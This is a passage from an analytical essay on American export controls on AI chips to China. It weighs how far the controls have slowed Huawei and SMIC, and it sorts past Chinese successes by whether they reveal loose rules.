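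- **Chips that China got anyway.** Nanos and colleagues say restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment, that is roughly a million H100s. Chips rented abroad would reduce the loss further.
- **Better Chinese chips.** Without controls, Huawei could have used TSMC's factories and Korean memory, so China has lost more than its purchases from Nvidia.
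- **Chinese investment.** Some of Huawei's present output exists only because the controls gave it customers and government support.
- **Beijing's own choices.** Chinese officials have held back imports of chips that Washington licensed, and might have limited purchases from Nvidia in any case.

The loss is probably still large, but nobody can put a reliable number on it. *Balancing the Ledger*, written after the October 2023 update, called the idea that controls could significantly slow China "a hypothesis—nothing more". The hypothesis looks stronger now, mainly because of memory. The version of the Ascend 950 that Huawei was mass-producing in early 2026 has only half the memory speed of the 910C. According to Epoch AI, Huawei used a slower type of memory because it could not get enough HBM. A change like this is better evidence than a wide gap because it connects a particular restriction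 to a particular compromise.

Other parts of the gap have other causes. SMIC struggles to make smaller transistors largely because it lacks extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Dutch government began withholding in 2019, three years before the country-wide American controls. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* treats Huawei's weak software as a separate problem from the equipment controls. The gap also grows when Nvidia improves. McGuire expects Nvidia's best chip, now five times as powerful as Huawei's, to be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Nvidia's progress alone could produce that change if Huawei's chips stayed the same.

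Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. That fits the evidence on memory chips, where Chinese production is rising from a low base.

### When a weak effect points to lax rules

Whether a Chinese success shows that the controls are too loose depends on how it came about, though critics often treat each one as proof.

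| What happened | Main reason | What it says about the rules |
|---|---|---|
| China kept most of its supplies during the 1950s embargo | Other countries sold it the goods | The American rules were strict, but too few suppliers followed them |
| SMIC made a 7 nm chip for Huawei's phone in 2023 | It had foreign deep ultraviolet machines | The equipment rules had gaps, and allies acted late |
| DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s | The chips were legal when Nvidia sold them | The 2022 limit was too loose |
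| Chinese military institutes obtained American processors | They bought through shell companies and resellers | The rules were strict on paper, but enforcement was weak |
| Chinese engineers wrote more efficient AI software | They were short of chips | Nothing lax, and perhaps a sign that the controls were working |

Some cases have more than one cause. The memory maker CXMT is learning to make HBM through its own research, which no export rule can prevent, but it also benefits from being off the Entity List.

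A strong effect can also be misleading evidence that controls are strict. Beijing, not Washington, kept H20 sales low in late 2025. The Soviet Union ended the Cold War far behind in computers, even though its agents had spent decades evading CoCom controls to obtain Western machines.
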